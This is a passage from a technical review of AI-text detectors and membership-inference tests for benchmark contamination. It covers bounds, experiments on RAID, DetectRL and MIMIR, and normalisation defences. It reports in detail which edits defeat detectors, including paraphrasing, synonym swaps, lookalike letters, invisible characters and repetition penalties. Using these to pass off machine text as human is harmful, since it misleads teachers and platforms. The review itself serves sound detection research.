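Wong and colleagues prove a limit on how far the neighbours' prediction can be from the source model's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total absolute difference between the two distributions is no more than

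$$Lr+V\sqrt{\frac{\log(2V/\delta)}{2k}},$$

where $r$ is the neighbours' average distance, $k$ is their effective number, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $L$ measures how quickly the source model's predictions change with the context. The formula shows why it helps to have many close neighbours, and the method uses that trade-off to choose how many to include at each token. It guarantees nothing in practice, however. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 1,000 neighbours and $\delta=0.05$, the second term alone is more than 4,000, while two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2.

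The experimental results are better evidence. On news, stories, research papers and biomedical answers written by eight commercial models, Binoculars with the Falcon-7B pair averaged an AUROC of 0.974 without the correction and 0.990 with it. The largest gain was on text from Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 0.920 to 0.975. Fast-DetectGPT rose from 0.893 to 0.954, but that comparison also replaced its GPT-J and GPT-Neo models with the Falcon pair, so the correction may not account for the whole gain.

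Uncorrected Binoculars scored 0.97 in these tests, compared with 0.60 in the October experiment, even though the commercial models had continued the first 30 tokens of human texts in most of these tests, as in much of the October experiment. The results from Falcon-7B on OLMo's text suggest that the scoring model accounts for much of the gap. The rest is probably due to the newer source models and shorter biomedical answers in the October experiment.

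### Results on current models

The newest models Wong and colleagues test are Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both from early 2025, although they cite GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6 as examples of recent progress. The October experiment includes open models released in 2026, but these are much weaker than the best commercial ones. *SPADE* and Bao, Ren and colleagues both use RAID, which contains no text from models newer than GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

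None of these studies tests a frontier model from late 2026. The closest evidence is Kempton and colleagues' test on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which Binoculars did poorly with a newer Falcon pair. In the October experiment, replacing Falcon-7B with a newer Falcon model lowered Binoculars' result from 0.83 to 0.65 on the same texts. The choice of scoring models may therefore explain some of the apparent decline on current commercial models. A test with the original Falcon-7B pair would show how much.

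## Detection after paraphrasing and editing

The tests on prompted text gave each detector the model's exact output. In practice, someone may reword the text first, by hand or with a second model. Rewording should hurt a likelihood test because the test relies on the source model's word choices, and rewording replaces those while keeping the meaning. In the kettle example, "boil" had a surprisal of 1 bit. If an editor changes it to "sing", one of the 1,024 unlikely words, the sentence means much the same but the surprisal rises to 12 bits.

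DetectGPT coped fairly well when T5 replaced nearly a quarter of a text, but a paraphraser can change every sentence.

### The argument of 2023

In *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues trained DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 that rewords whole paragraphs. At a false positive rate of 1%, DetectGPT detected 70.3% of machine-generated texts before DIPPER paraphrased them and 4.6% afterwards.

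One proposed defence against paraphrasing uses retrieval instead of likelihood. The company that runs a model stores everything the model writes, and a checker searches the store for a passage that means the same as the suspect text. With 15 million stored passages, the search found 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts at a false positive rate of 1%. The method only works for models whose owners keep such a store and let others search it, so it can't catch text from an open model running on someone's own computer.

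Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, also weakened several detectors by paraphrasing, and argued that the problem is fundamental. Their argument uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. A detector flags some set of texts. Model output falls in that set at the true positive rate and human writing at the false positive rate, so the first rate can exceed the second by at most the total variation distance, $\delta$. The best possible curve therefore starts at $\delta$, rises to 1 and stays there. The area under it gives

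$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le\tfrac12+\delta-\tfrac{\delta^2}{2}.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68, and none can catch more than 21% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%. If $\delta$ is 0.8, the AUROC limit is 0.98.

The bound covers every detector, including future ones. But it doesn't show that $\delta$ is small for real models, and test results can show that it isn't. For example, an AUROC of 0.96 is possible only if $\delta$ is at least 0.72 for the texts in that test. The pessimistic conclusion depends on the prediction that better models and paraphrasers will keep shrinking $\delta$.

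Souradip Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2024) that the distance grows with the amount of text. Suppose human writers use word A half the time and word B half the time, while a model uses A 60% of the time. For a single word, the distance is 0.1 and the best AUROC is 0.55. In 100 independent words, the model uses A about 60 times and a person about 50 times, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92. With 400 words, the AUROC is above 0.99. In general, the amount of text a detector needs grows with $1/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the distance for one sample, so halving $\delta$ quadruples the amount.

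The two results are compatible, because the first concerns a text of fixed length and the second lets the length grow. The second result applies best to many separate samples from one source, such as a year of posts from a suspected bot. A teacher with one essay can't ask for more text, and the sentences in an essay depend on each other, so each adds less evidence than an independent sample would. The second result also holds only if some difference between human and machine text survives paraphrasing.

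Enough editing can remove that difference altogether. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, calculate how much it takes when an editor may replace a share $\varepsilon$ of a model's tokens with anything. Let $R$ be the largest ratio of the model's probability for a word to a human writer's, over all words and contexts, using the human writer who most resembles the model. Reliable detection is impossible when

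$$\varepsilon\ge 1-\frac{1}{R}.$$

In the two-word example, $R$ is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, so the limit is one word in six. If an editor replaces a random sixth of the model's words with B, word A makes up five sixths of 60%, or 50%, as it does in human text. No test can then tell the edited text from human text, however long it is. Below the limit, a suitable test makes fewer and fewer errors of both kinds as the text gets longer.

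This limit applies to an ideal editor who knows both distributions. If the model favours even one word ten times as strongly as the most similar human writer does, a perfect disguise may require replacing 90% of the text. The proof assumes that each word depends on a fixed number of earlier ones.

### RAID: which edits do the damage

Experimental results are less uniform than those from 2023. For RAID, Dugan and colleagues collected about 2,000 human-written documents from each of eight domains: scientific abstracts, books, news, poetry, recipes, Reddit posts, reviews and Wikipedia. Eleven models then wrote texts from the same titles, using up to four decoding settings. They either always took the most likely word or sampled at random, each with and without a repetition penalty. The researchers made eleven edited versions of every machine text, bringing the total to over six million texts.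 They assumed that the editor has one attempt and knows nothing about the detector, and they kept the edits hard to notice.

These are the percentages of machine texts that four of the twelve detectors caught at a false positive rate of 5%. Binoculars and GLTR use a language model's predictions. The RoBERTa detector is a classifier trained on GPT-2 text, and Originality is a commercial service.

| Edit | Binoculars | GLTR | RoBERTa | Originality |
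|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 62.6 | 56.7 | 85.0 |
| Paraphrase by DIPPER | 80.3 | 47.2 | 72.9 | 96.7 |
| Synonyms | 43.5 | 31.2 | 79.4 | 96.5 |
| Misspellings | 78.0 | 59.8 | 39.5 | 78.6 |
| Lookalike letters | 37.7 | 24.3 | 21.3 | 9.3 |
| Extra spaces | 70.1 | 45.8 | 40.1 | 84.9 |
| Missing articles | 74.3 | 52.1 | 33.2 | 71.4 |

Paraphrasing hurt GLTR but not Binoculars. Li and colleagues found a similar difference between detectors when they tested seven on a sample of RAID, again at a 5% false positive rate. Plain likelihood caught 59% of texts with alternative spellings, which change only a few words, but 28% of paraphrased texts. Binoculars caught 79% and 81%, respectively, and the difference between surprisal and entropy caught 73% and 76%. Paraphrasing with DIPPER probably raises both the text's surprisal and the surprisal the scoring model expects, so it has little effect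 on a detector that compares the two.

Replacing only a small share of the words with synonyms hurt Binoculars' detection far more than paraphrasing did. This is probably because a swapped word is surprising in an otherwise unchanged sentence, whereas a paraphraser writes a new sentence whose words fit together.

Changing how the model generates text can affect detection more than editing the text afterwards. A repetition penalty lowered accuracy by up to 38 percentage points. On news, Binoculars caught every text that GPT-4 generated by always choosing the most likely word, but only 0.1% of those sampled from the base version of Mistral-7B with a repetition penalty. Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate ranged from 100% on the same GPT-4 texts to zero on texts sampled from MPT-30B with the penalty. These comparisons vary both the source model and the generation settings, because only the open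 models offered a repetition penalty. The source model also affects detection. Across all domains and settings, Binoculars caught 92% of texts from the chat version of Mistral-7B and 62% from its base version.

### The cost at a very low false positive rate

A website that screens every post needs to flag far fewer than 5% of its human writers. Cui, Meng and Tang (2026), in *NormDetect*, set the threshold so that Binoculars would flag about one human text in 1,000, then tested it on 600 machine texts from RAID. Binoculars caught 75.5% of the unedited texts and 45.9% of the paraphrased ones. Each type of edit had only about 50 texts, so the figures are imprecise, but the drop is large. Paraphrasing seems to move many machine texts closer to human ones, but not past the looser threshold that Dugan and colleagues used.

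Lookalike letters and invisible characters reduced detection even more, and Binoculars detected only 4.2% and 2.0% of the texts, respectively. A reader sees no change, but the scoring model processes the altered words as many small fragments instead of whole words. Texts with lookalike letters averaged 489 tokens, compared with 327 after cleaning.

Cleaning the text before scoring it, known as normalisation, solves most of this problem. NormDetect converts 37 Greek and Cyrillic letters to the Latin letters they resemble, standardises punctuation and deletes invisible characters. This raised the share of altered texts that Binoculars caught to 56.3% for lookalike letters and 62.0% for invisible characters, without flagging any more of the 7,521 human-written texts. A table of lookalikes is essential for converting the letters. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical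 Amplification*, found that the usual Unicode clean-up had no effect on a RoBERTa detector's failures, because the clean-up treats a Cyrillic letter and the Latin letter it resembles as different characters. Using a table of lookalikes cut the share of altered texts that the detector missed from 41% to 2%.

Cleaning can't undo a paraphrase, so NormDetect adds a small classifier for each section of a website, such as reviews or recipes. Its inputs are eight statistics from the same two scoring runs, including how much the surprisal varies within a text. The final score is

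$$(1-\kappa)\,z+\kappa h,$$

where $z$ is the Binoculars score of the cleaned text, reversed so that high values indicate a machine, and $h$ is the classifier's output. Both are on a standard scale. The program chose a weight $\kappa$ of 0.4 by testing several values on training data.

The combination caught 56.8% of paraphrased texts. Across all types of text, it caught 55.5%, compared with 50.5% for Binoculars with cleaning and 41.3% without. A DeBERTa classifier trained on the same labelled texts caught 82.8%. Cui and colleagues ruled it out because two wrong flags among only 521 human reviews meant they couldn't be confident that its false positive rate was below 1% in every section. Across all 7,521 human texts, it wrongly flagged seven, one fewer than NormDetect. It may still do worse than NormDetect on new generators or new kinds of edit, since its training data covered the ones in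 the test.

Results also depend on the scoring models. With a pair of Gemma 4 models in place of Falcon-7B, Binoculars caught 1.3% of the texts even after cleaning, and NormDetect caught about 14%.

### Using neighbouring tokens

Other recent methods try to get more evidence from the token scores before averaging them. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Detection Scores*, found that neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores and that scores near the start of a text are unstable. Their method therefore moves each token's score closer to those of its neighbours and gives less weight to the first few tokens.

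The adjustment treats each score as the probability that a token is machine-like. If a token has a probability of 0.4 and both neighbours have 0.8, the neighbours provide 1.6 units of support for "machine" and 0.4 for "human", a difference of 1.2. With an adjustment strength of 0.5, the method multiplies the token's odds by $e^{2\times0.5\times1.2}$, or about 3.3, which raises its probability from 0.4 to about 0.69. The method updates every token this way several times. It learns only four strengths from labelled texts, so it can memorise little of its training data.

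The researchers tested the method on DetectRL, a collection that includes texts by ChatGPT, Google's PaLM and Llama-2-70B, and paraphrased and mixed versions. After training on Llama-2 text, the method raised the average AUROC on unedited text from 0.72 to 0.81 for the likelihood detector and from 0.72 to 0.83 for the log-rank detector. It also improved detection after DIPPER reworded the texts and after a second method polished them. But the adjustment doesn't suit every detector. In a separate test on student essays, it raised Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC from 0.69 to 0.80 but lowered it on Claude's essays from 0.75 to 0.59.

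A follow-up paper, *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), adds measures of how stable the scores are over the whole text, because neighbouring tokens alone can't show the text's overall pattern.

### Learning style by undoing paraphrases

Paraphrases can also serve as training data. In *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) had Mistral-7B paraphrase posts by more than 63,000 Reddit users, then trained a small language model to recover the originals. The model receives the paraphrase, a fixed list of numbers representing the original's meaning, and a second list from a network that trains along with it. Because the paraphrase and the first list already supply the meaning, the second list is useful only if it captures what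 the paraphrase changed, such as punctuation, sentence structure and word choice, which the researchers define as style.

To detect text from a particular model, the program averages the style lists of a few known samples from that model and measures how closely a new text matches the average. The researchers graded it by the area under the curve at false positive rates up to 1%, on a scale where guessing scores about 50. With one sample it scored 69, the same as Binoculars, and with five it scored 96. Unlike Binoculars, the program needs samples from the suspected model.

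The detector's performance still fell as DIPPER paraphrased a larger share of the texts. It was much more robust when the known samples included some of DIPPER's paraphrases, which let it look for the paraphraser's style as well as the source model's.

### When rewriting makes detection easier

A paraphraser is usually a language model too. It removes some of the source model's word choices but replaces them with its own, which may be just as predictable. Suppose that the source model's words have an average machine-likeness score of $a$, the paraphraser's have $b$, and the paraphraser replaces a share $r$ of the words. As a rough approximation that ignores changes in context, the new average is

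$$(1-r)a+rb.$$

If half the words change and $b$ is 0.2, a source score of 0.3 falls to 0.25, but a source score of 0.1 rises to 0.15. Paraphrasing should therefore help a detector when it scores the paraphraser's wording as more machine-like than the original. DIPPER may have weakened DetectGPT so much because DetectGPT looks for probability peaks specific to one model, which a different model's rewording would disrupt.

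In RAID, paraphrasing raised the share of texts that the RoBERTa detector caught from 56.7% to 72.9%, and the share that Originality caught from 85.0% to 96.7%. Dugan and colleagues suggest that the paraphraser, DIPPER, made the texts more like the ones the RoBERTa detector had learned from. They note that DIPPER is based on T5, which dates from about the same time as GPT-2 and RoBERTa and had similar training data.

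*Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* tests detectors on text from OLMo-3.1-32B that a T5-based model had paraphrased, alongside human texts that were not paraphrased. Paraphrasing raised the AUROC of IRM, the implicit reward model detector. RelPPR, which measures peaks in entropy, lost accuracy but still had the highest AUROC of the methods compared. The paper doesn't explain IRM's improvement. IRM compares an instruction-trained model with its base version, and it may have responded to the paraphraser's wording. That would have raised its AUROC because only the machine texts were paraphrased.

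A fairer test also paraphrases human texts. Cui and colleagues did this with 1,000 human texts, keeping the threshold that should flag about one in 1,000. After DIPPER reworded the texts, the upper confidence limit on the false positive rate exceeded 1% for every detector they plotted, so each wrongly flagged at least five texts. For NormDetect, no other edit raised the limit above 1%. This is good evidence that a model's paraphrase adds a machine signal, although it may affect only a small share of human texts. A detector can therefore correctly identify a model's wording but misidentify the author, for example when someone uses a model to polish their own essay.

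In an October 2026 study, Creanga and Dinu asked Mistral-7B to make machine texts sound more human, in three rounds of rewriting. Their figures show that the texts became slightly harder to detect. The RoBERTa detector's average score fell from 0.9999 to 0.9491, and the share of texts that escaped detection rose from zero to 5%. Their abstract, however, says that the rewritten texts became easier to detect.

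Creanga and Dinu attribute the detector's robustness to vocabulary. After rewriting, the ratio of different verbs to total verbs rose from 0.77 to 0.92, further from the human average of 0.57. But the rewritten texts averaged only 18 verbs, compared with about 50 in machine texts and 62 in human ones. Shorter texts repeat fewer verbs, so length alone could account for much of the increase.

The detector caught 95% of the rewritten texts, but this is not very impressive because it also flagged 76.3% of formal human writing at the same threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed these false positives but cut the share of machine texts it caught to 1.2%. The study is reasonable evidence that asking a model for a more human style doesn't reliably defeat a trained classifier. It doesn't show that humanizing makes text easier to detect, and it didn't test likelihood detectors on the rewritten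 texts.

### Texts by a person and a model together

Someone may also write part of a text and have a model write the rest. The human part then dilutes the evidence. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, extend the result about longer texts to this case. If a share $\alpha$ of the sentences in a machine text follows the human distribution and sentences are independent, the number needed for an AUROC of $A$ grows in proportion to

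$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^2\delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{1-A},$$

where $\delta$ is the distance between single human and machine sentences. A text that is half human needs four times as many sentences as a wholly machine-like one, and a text that is 80% human needs 25 times as many. Dependence between sentences raises the requirement further.

Even text written entirely by a model can contain human-like sentences. The researchers found some sentences that were identical in human and machine texts, typically stock phrases such as "Thank you for your letter". They propose removing the passages that a detector confidently labels as human, then scoring the rest. They report improvements on both paraphrased and mixed texts. The removal has to apply to every text, including those by people, because authorship isn't known in advance. A human text may look more machine-like after losing its most human passages,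 so anyone using this method needs to set the threshold on human texts processed the same way.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of mixing directly, by replacing parts of machine texts with human passages. They used news, stories and encyclopaedia text from three open models. These are the percentages caught at a false positive rate of 5%:

| Detector | No replacement | 20% replaced in random places | 20% replaced at the end |
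|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 92.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 |
| Binoculars with clipping | 92.5 | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| Likelihood | 62.6 | 9.2 | 21.0 |
| Likelihood with clipping | 59.7 | 16.8 | 28.7 |

Clipping limits how strongly a single token can count as evidence for a human author. If nine tokens each score 0.5 towards "machine" and a tenth, from a human passage, scores −6, the average is −0.15 and the text looks human-written. With scores clipped at −1, the average rises to 0.35 and the text looks machine-written. The large improvement for Binoculars suggests that a few very surprising tokens caused most of its losses.

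Clipping also discards evidence of human authorship, and it lowered detection of unmixed text for five of the seven detectors. It did not improve Binoculars' detection of RAID's paraphrased texts, probably because a paraphrase changes many tokens slightly instead of a few drastically.

The passages in this experiment came from separate human texts, so the joins may have been more abrupt than in a document that a person and a model edited together. The neighbour adjustment improved most detectors on DetectRL's mixed texts, but training on mixed texts was no better than training on unmixed ones. A single score for the whole document can't show which parts came from the model. Scoring each sentence separately would, but one sentence often contains too little evidence for a reliable decision.

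## The same scores as a test of whether a text was in the training data

A text can be easy to predict because a model wrote it or because the scoring model trained on it. Testing whether a text was in a model's training data is called membership inference. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (Naseh and Mireshghallah, 2025) lists several uses for it, including finding leaks of private information, copyright violations and test questions in the training data.

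Benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, can raise a model's score without improving the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026, *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*). For example, a model that can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions and has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of them will score 68%.

Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data for test questions. Even a developer can miss some copies, because rephrased questions often get past filters that look for shared word sequences, as *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) notes. Membership inference doesn't require searching the training data, because it uses only the model and the text.

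### One best score for both tasks

Koike and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the likelihood ratio that is best for detection is also best for membership inference. They compare a training set of $N$ random samples of human writing with one made up of $N-1$ such samples and a copy of $x$, the text being tested.

The proof assumes that the model has unlimited capacity and fits its training set perfectly. A text $x$ that appears $k$ times in a training set of $N$ texts then has probability $k/N$ under the model.

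Take a training set of ten texts, and let $x$ be a short text that makes up a tenth of human writing. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each number of copies:

| Copies of $x$ | Chance with ten random texts | Chance with nine random texts and one added copy | Second chance divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.349 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.387 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.194 | 0.387 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.057 | 0.172 | 3 |

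With two copies, the model's probability for $x$ is 0.2 and the human probability is 0.1, so their ratio is 2, the same as in the last column. This holds for any numbers. With $q$ for the human probability,

$$\frac{\binom{N-1}{k-1}q^{k-1}(1-q)^{N-k}}{\binom{N}{k}q^{k}(1-q)^{N-k}}=\frac{k/N}{q}.$$

The right-hand side is the model's probability divided by the human probability.

Koike and colleagues show that the model's probabilities for other texts add no further evidence about whether someone added a copy of $x$ to the training set. If the set has two copies of $x$, the other eight texts are random samples of the rest of human writing, whether or not someone added one of those copies. If a text $y$ makes up a fifth of that remaining writing, its number of copies follows a binomial distribution with eight draws, a probability of 0.2 and a mean of 1.6 in both cases, so knowing that number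 doesn't help show whether someone added $x$.

The theorem also limits the advantage of the best test, meaning how far its accuracy can exceed the 50% expected from guessing:

$$\text{advantage}\le\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{human}}\,\|\,P_{\text{model}})}{8}}.$$

A divergence of 0.02 nats would limit accuracy to 55%. At 2 nats the limit is 100%, so the bound doesn't constrain accuracy. A 200-token text reaches that level if the two distributions diverge by an average of only 0.01 nats per token. The bound is also uninformative for the perfectly fitted model in the proof. That model gives zero probability to every text outside its training set, so the divergence is infinite unless the training set includes everything people might write.

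Unlike the model in the proof, real language models give some probability to texts they never trained on, and developers typically train them on most of their data only once. One exposure to a passage may raise its probability only slightly, and similar passages elsewhere in the data can raise it too. A high probability may therefore mean only that a text is ordinary. Koike and colleagues acknowledge that other measures may work better than the model's probability when a model trains on its data only once.

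### Matching formulas

Researchers working on the two tasks independently arrived at similar scores. In the table below, $\mathcal{L}$ is a text's total surprisal, $\tilde{x}$ is an altered version of $x$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability of a token drawn from the model's predicted distribution at position $i$.

| Detector | Score | Membership test | Score |
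|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | $\mathcal{L}(x)-\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x})]$ | Neighborhood attack | $\mathcal{L}(x)-\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x})]$ |
| Fast-DetectGPT | $\frac{\sum_i(\log p(x_i)-\mu_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}}$ | Min-K%++ | Average of the lowest $k$% of $\frac{\log p(x_i)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$ |
| Binoculars | $\mathcal{L}(x)$ divided by the surprisal one model expects from another | Zlib | $\mathcal{L}(x)$ divided by the text's compressed size |

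(The DetectGPT formula has the opposite sign from the perturbation discrepancy because it uses surprisal instead of log probability.)

Min-K%++ builds on Min-K%, which *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced. Min-K% relies on the idea that a text from the training data should contain few words that the model finds very unlikely. It therefore ignores most of the text and averages the log probabilities of the least likely $k$% of tokens:

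$$\text{Min-K\%}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i}),$$

where $S$ is the set of those tokens. A high score suggests that the model trained on the text. The paper tried values of $k$ from 10 to 50 and found that 20 worked best.

The five words in "The kettle began to whistle" had surprisals of 3, 8, 4, 1 and 2 bits. The least likely fifth of the words is "kettle", so the score is −8. If training on the sentence cut the surprisal of "kettle" to 5 bits and changed nothing else, the score would rise to −5, while the average surprisal would fall only from 3.6 to 3.0 bits.

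Like Fast-DetectGPT, Min-K%++ allows for how predictable each position is. It standardises each token's log probability before it selects the lowest ones. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives the token score as

$$z_i=\frac{\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

The final score is the average of the lowest $k$% of these values. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the method is based on the observation that training samples tend to sit at local peaks of the model's distribution. Mitchell and colleagues make the same claim about a model's own output.

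Suppose a text has ten positions, each with three possible words whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The token scores for these words are 0.92, −0.48 and −1.59, as in the earlier Fast-DetectGPT example. The text uses the most likely word six times, the second three times and the third once. With $k=20$, Min-K%++ averages the two lowest scores, −1.59 and −0.48, and gives about −1.03. Fast-DetectGPT uses all ten positions and gives about 0.8.

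### Testing each method on both tasks

Koike and colleagues tested 15 methods on both tasks. For membership inference, they used five Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and the MIMIR test set. Its texts came from the Pile, the public collection the Pythia models were trained on, and included Wikipedia, general web pages, biomedical papers, arXiv papers and Hacker News discussions. Members came from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its test portion, with a filter to remove overlapping passages.

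The detection test used the eight domains of RAID, with texts from GPT-2 XL and the chat versions of MPT-30B and Llama-2-70B. In both tests, the methods had access to the examined model's probabilities.

The two rankings of the 15 methods had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Among the ten methods that did best on the membership task, the correlation was 0.78. Binoculars came first on both tasks, although Hans and colleagues designed it only for detection.

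The rankings don't show how much harder membership inference was. These are average AUROCs for some of the methods, calculated from Koike and colleagues' detailed results:

| Method | Membership, all five models | Membership, largest model | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.545 | 0.575 | 0.999 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.544 | 0.582 | 0.994 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.543 | 0.574 | 0.984 |
| Reference | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.631 |
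| Zlib | 0.535 | 0.550 | 0.812 |
| Likelihood | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.973 |
| DetectGPT / Neighborhood | 0.526 | 0.539 | 0.819 |

Binoculars identified machine text almost perfectly, but it ranked a training text above an unseen one only 54.5% of the time. On membership, it beat Fast-DetectGPT by less than 0.1 percentage points and plain likelihood by about 1 point, so a different sample of texts could easily change the order. The experiment is good evidence that the methods respond to similar properties of a text, but it doesn't make Binoculars a useful membership test.

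The reference method did worst of all the methods on detection, which fits poorly with the theory. It subtracts a smaller model's surprisal from the main model's, which seems like the most direct way to estimate the logarithm of the ideal ratio. It probably did badly because the smaller model also predicts machine text well, which makes it a poor substitute for human writers.

### Why zlib transfers poorly

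Zlib is a common compression program that replaces repeated strings with short codes. Dividing a text's surprisal by its compressed size corrects for simple or repetitive writing, which any model can predict easily. In MIMIR, people wrote both the members and the non-members, and the two groups compress about equally well, so the correction doesn't remove any difference due to training.

Machine text has lower surprisal and is easier to compress than human text, so in detection both the numerator and the denominator of the zlib score fall. Suppose a human text has a surprisal of 600 bits and a compressed size of 3,000 bits, while a machine text has 400 and 2,000. Surprisal alone separates them, but both have a zlib score of 0.2. Koike and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Zlib ranked tenth of the 15 methods on membership and fourteenth on detection.

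### Better results from unmatched texts

Membership tests have often looked much stronger on other test sets than on MIMIR. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* reported an average AUROC of 0.72 for Min-K% on its own test set, WikiMIA. According to *Gap-K%* (2026), WikiMIA consists of Wikipedia pages about events, labelled by date as training or non-training text. A program could label many of those pages correctly from the names and years in them, without using the model.

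*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* confirmed that this problem is widespread. On eight published test sets, methods that did not use the model outperformed the best membership tests. A high AUROC on such data is therefore weak evidence that a test can detect whether a text was in the training data.

In *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026), Shi, Xiang and colleagues published a stricter comparison based on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. They also removed any non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-token sequences with the training data. A classifier that saw only which words each text contained averaged an AUROC of 0.50, so vocabulary alone did not separate members from non-members.

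Zlib was the best of the 15 methods that needed no labelled examples, with an average of 0.68. Min-K% reached 0.66, plain perplexity 0.65 and Min-K%++ only 0.56. On MIMIR, however, Min-K%++ beat all three, so no membership test is reliably the best. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the members and non-members, AUROCs changed by up to 0.42.

Curated mathematics, such as the school-level problems in the benchmark GSM8K, was much easier to identify than other training data. This is encouraging for contamination tests, although it may not apply to other kinds of benchmark.

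### Mistaking machine text for training data

Naseh and Mireshghallah tested what happens when a model writes the non-members. They examined GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, using human-written members and non-members from MIMIR. They then had several models write continuations of up to 200 tokens from the first 30 tokens of each non-member. These continuations weren't in GPT-Neo's training data, so a working membership test should still have ranked the members higher.

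These are the AUROCs on Wikipedia text:

| Writer of the non-members | Likelihood | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | Reference | Zlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-Neo itself | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

When the non-members were GPT-Neo's own text, Min-K%++ ranked them as more likely to be training data than the actual members 98% of the time. Text from other models also misled Min-K%++, likelihood and Min-K%. The effect was weaker on arXiv papers, where likelihood still scored 0.61 against GPT-3.5's texts, down from 0.78 against human ones.

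Naseh and Mireshghallah single out zlib as the exception and leave the reason open. Koike and colleagues' later finding about compression suggests an explanation. Machine text compresses well, which shrinks the score's denominator and raises the score, so the text looks less like training data. Zlib can therefore classify machine-written non-members correctly just because they compress well. Its AUROC was 0.96 with non-members written by Llama 2, compared with 0.62 with human-written ones. The members were the same in both cases, so much of the improvement must have come from differences between machine and human text, not from better detection of training data.

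A high score therefore can't show whether a model memorised a text or a similar model wrote it. If a model wrote a benchmark's questions, they may score high on every similar model, including models that never trained on them, so a contamination check could wrongly find contamination. If people wrote the questions and the checker compares them with machine-written paraphrases, the paraphrases may score as high as the memorised originals, which would hide real contamination. Detectors can make the reverse mistake and label memorised text as machine-written, as when Binoculars flags the US Constitution.

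Some contamination tests have the model complete a question, much as DNA-GPT does with a suspect text. But *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites evidence that models can complete text word for word without having trained on it, so a match can occur because the text is predictable rather than because the model memorized it.

### Separating memory from predictability

A more reliable approach is to score the same text with two models that differ only in whether they trained on it. Shihab and colleagues did this in 2026 with the smallest of the Pythia models used above. They continued its training in five pairs of runs. One run in each pair included four copies each of 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The other, clean run left them out but was otherwise the same. In each run, they measured the gap between the scores of these questions and those of 200 held-out ones,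 then subtracted the clean run's gap from that of the run it was paired with.

If a question is easy to predict even without training on it, both models should predict it well, so subtracting one model's score from the other's removes most of that effect. Exact copies left the strongest trace, followed by paraphrases and then versions with the words shuffled. The apparent trace from training on the answers alone was due to drift in the baseline. The method works well as an experiment, but outsiders rarely have an otherwise identical version of a commercial model that wasn't trained on the questions.

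Comparing different orders of the questions can also separate the two causes, and *How Much Is Left Matters* lists this among existing contamination tests. A model trained on a benchmark file may give the questions a higher probability in their published order than in a random order. Machine authorship of the individual questions can't explain the difference, because every order contains the same questions. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the file has a 1 in 100 chance of giving it a higher probability than each of 99 random orders. The test can miss contamination if the model saw the questions separately.

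*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes CoDeC, a method that measures how a model's confidence on a text changes when other examples from the same dataset precede it. Because both measurements use the same model and text, the comparison should remove at least some of the effect of the text's ordinary predictability.

Testing a whole benchmark is also easier than testing one question, because weak evidence adds up. Shihab and colleagues estimate the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting contamination, at a false positive rate of 5%, as

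$$m\approx\left(\frac{2.486}{\alpha e}\right)^2,$$

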